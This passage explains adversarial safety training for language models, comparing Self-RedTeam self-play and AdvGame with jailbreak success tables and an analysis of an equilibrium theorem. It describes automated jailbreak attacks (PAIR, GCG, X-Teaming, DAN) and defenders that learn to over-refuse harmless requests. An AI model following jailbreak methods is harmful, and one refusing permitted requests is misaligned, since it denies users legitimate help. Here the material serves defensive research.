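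These thresholds depend on the attacks that Zhang and colleagues found. Under the later PA-AD attack on Ant, the ordinary agent's return is −2,580 and the robust agent's is 220, which raises the threshold from 7 to about 10 per cent. The calculation also does not suit a designer who cannot accept a single bad failure, or who expects a weak policy to attract attackers.

The weighted objective in Nie and colleagues (2025) and the adjustable attacks in *Reward-Preserving Attacks* (2026) reduce this drawback by giving up some worst-case protection.

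### Self-play for language models

Developers of large language models face a similar problem. They train a model to refuse harmful requests, users find wordings, called jailbreaks, that get around the training, and the developers then train the model on those jailbreaks.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, replace this cycle with a game called Self-RedTeam. One language model plays both roles and learns from both at once. In the role of attacker, it receives a request and rewrites it. As defender, it sees only the rewritten request and answers it. A separate judge model labels the request as harmful or harmless, and the answer as harmful or harmless, and decides whether the answer is a refusal. With y_A as the attacker's prompt, y_D as the defender's response and r as the judge's score, the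 game is

min_{π_A} max_{π_D} E[ r(y_A, y_D) ]

If the judge scored responses only on harm, the defender would learn to refuse everything. To prevent this, half of the original requests are harmless, and the attacker also wins if it gets the defender to refuse one of them. Both roles can reason before they write, and each role's reasoning is hidden from the other.

Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B. The first two columns of figures show the share of disguised harmful requests from two test sets that drew a harmful answer. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to ordinary questions over GPT-4o's.

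| Training | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmless requests answered | Preferred to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2% | 13.1% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 8.3% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks and ordinary examples | 50.5% | 8.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play and ordinary examples | 37.2% | 6.4% | 96.9% | 38.1% |
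| Self-play without private reasoning | 30.8% | 3.1% | 94.8% | 37.7% |

Self-play made the model safer than training on fixed attacks did, but it refused slightly more harmless requests. Pure self-play also made its answers to ordinary questions much worse. Mixing in examples of good answers to such questions fixed this but made the model somewhat less safe, a trade-off similar to the one for robots. Leaving out the private reasoning worked about as well for this model, but it made the Llama models refuse nearly half of the harmless requests.

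The changing defender also kept the attacker from becoming predictable. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3 per cent of its attacks, while in self-play no tactic made up more than 30 per cent of attacks.

The trained models remained far from secure. Liu and colleagues tested them with X-Teaming, an automated attack that adapts over several turns of conversation. It succeeded against the original Qwen2.5-14B in 76 per cent of cases and against the trained version in 66 per cent.

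### What the equilibrium theorem assumes

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of their game, the defender gives a safe response to every prompt. The judge's score is −1 for an unsafe response and at least 0 for a safe one. Suppose the defender answered some prompt unsafely at equilibrium. An attacker could lower the score to −1 by always sending that prompt, so the equilibrium attacker must keep the score at least that low. But the defender could then raise the score to at least 0 by refusing every prompt, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

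The theorem defines safety by the judge's score, so any error in the judge carries over to the guarantee. It also assumes that a refusal never scores below 0. In the rewards used for training, the defender gains or loses one amount depending on whether its response is harmful, and a second amount depending on whether it was right to refuse. Refusing everything earns at least 0 on every prompt if the second amount is no larger than the first.

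The proof assumes the defender always gives the same response to a given prompt, but language models usually sample their responses. Suppose the value of the game is 0 and the equilibrium attacker never sends a certain prompt. If the defender answers that prompt unsafely a third of the time, scoring −1, and scores 0.5 otherwise, its average score on the prompt is −1/3 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 0. The attacker gains nothing by switching to this prompt, so the equilibrium still holds. For a defender that randomises, the theorem therefore guarantees only a non-negative average score on each prompt.

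Training also rewards both roles for following a set format, and the attacker for preserving the intent of the original request. These rewards are not zero-sum. Liu and colleagues argue that the theorem still holds if one treats them as rules that restrict the players. Two of their rules are that the defender must not refuse harmless requests and that the attacker must remain able to produce them. But the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything and an attacker that always sends the same prompt, and these rules may forbid both. To work under the rules, the proof would need a permitted defender that is safe on every prompt and an attacker free to concentrate on any weakness.

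Finally, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium. The xy game shows that gradient training can fail to reach one even when each player controls a single number, and these models have billions of parameters. X-Teaming's 66 per cent success rate suggests that this defender was not at an equilibrium of any game that includes such attacks. Even if training did reach an equilibrium, the theorem would not cover longer conversations, because Self-RedTeam's attacker gets only one prompt per round.

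### A safety game that is not zero-sum

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a zero-sum game gives the attacker the wrong goal. A defender that answers a harmful request with gibberish scores badly, because it has neither helped nor politely declined. In a zero-sum game, this means the attacker scores well. The attacker may therefore learn to confuse the defender instead of finding persuasive disguises, which gives the defender little useful practice.

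The AdvGame method rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or avoids answering a harmless one. A gibberish response does neither, so both players have a reason to avoid it. The minimax guarantee no longer applies, because an attacker with these goals is not necessarily the one that harms the defender most.

AdvGame also uses separate networks for the attacker and the defender. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write harmful attacks on request is already unsafe. Their judge compares two answers and picks the better one, since language models are more reliable at comparing answers than at scoring them individually. Penalizing both players for moving far from their original behaviour gives the game a unique equilibrium, at least if each policy is a table of probabilities.

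Such a penalty can also make training more stable. In the xy game, suppose each player incurs a penalty of 0.05 times the square of its own number. With h = 0.1, each pair of simultaneous steps multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by about 0.995 instead of 1.005, so the players spiral inward.

The uniqueness argument lets the defender's policy depend on the original request and its label, although the real defender sees only the rewritten prompt. This makes no difference if the defender can tell from the prompt whether the request is harmful. If a harmful request and a harmless one can lead to the same prompt, the defender's best answer depends on how often the attacker rewrites each request into that prompt. The defender then has the same problem as an agent in an SA-MDP, which must choose one response for several true states.

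The table shows how often disguised harmful requests succeeded against versions of Qwen2.5-7B on three test sets. The judges and some settings differ from those of Liu and colleagues, so the figures are not comparable with those in the previous table. The last three rows show AdvGame with one part changed in each.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
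| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame with individual scores and a standard algorithm (GRPO) | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| AdvGame, main version | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Individual scores in place of comparisons | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging of networks | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

AdvGame did much better than Self-RedTeam, but most of the difference may have little to do with whether the game is zero-sum. The version of AdvGame most similar to Self-RedTeam, which uses individual scores and a standard algorithm, has a smaller advantage over it. AdvGame also used a larger judge and trained for up to 48 hours on 16 processors, whereas Liu and colleagues report training Self-RedTeam for two to four hours on four.

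Training the attacker also accounts for only part of the improvement. A defender that practised against a fixed attacker was almost as safe on HarmBench, though clearly less safe on WildJailbreak. In the main version, running averages of the two networks generate the prompts and answers used for training. Removing this averaging did far more damage than fixing the attacker. In the xy game, the average of the players' positions approaches the equilibrium even while the players circle it, so averaging may be damping a similar cycle here. Paulus and colleagues suggest instead that it keeps the model from overfitting to recent changes.

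AdvGame's defender also resisted PAIR, an adaptive attack that repeatedly refines a readable prompt. PAIR succeeded against 45.0 per cent of targets on the original Qwen model, 37.2 per cent after Self-RedTeam training and 7.2 per cent after AdvGame training. AdvGame had no such advantage against GCG, which searches for strings of characters that need not make sense and succeeded in 25.3 per cent of cases against AdvGame and 23.4 per cent against Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues had trained the defender only against readable attacks, so these strings lay outside the attacker's feasible set.

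The share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered fell by different amounts for different models. Qwen's rate fell from 100 to 94.4 per cent, and Llama 3.1-8B's fell from 98.8 to 69.9 per cent. Self-RedTeam lowered Llama's rate almost as far, to 72.8 per cent. Both methods reward the attacker for provoking such refusals, so training against an attacker at full strength should have removed this error from the defender.
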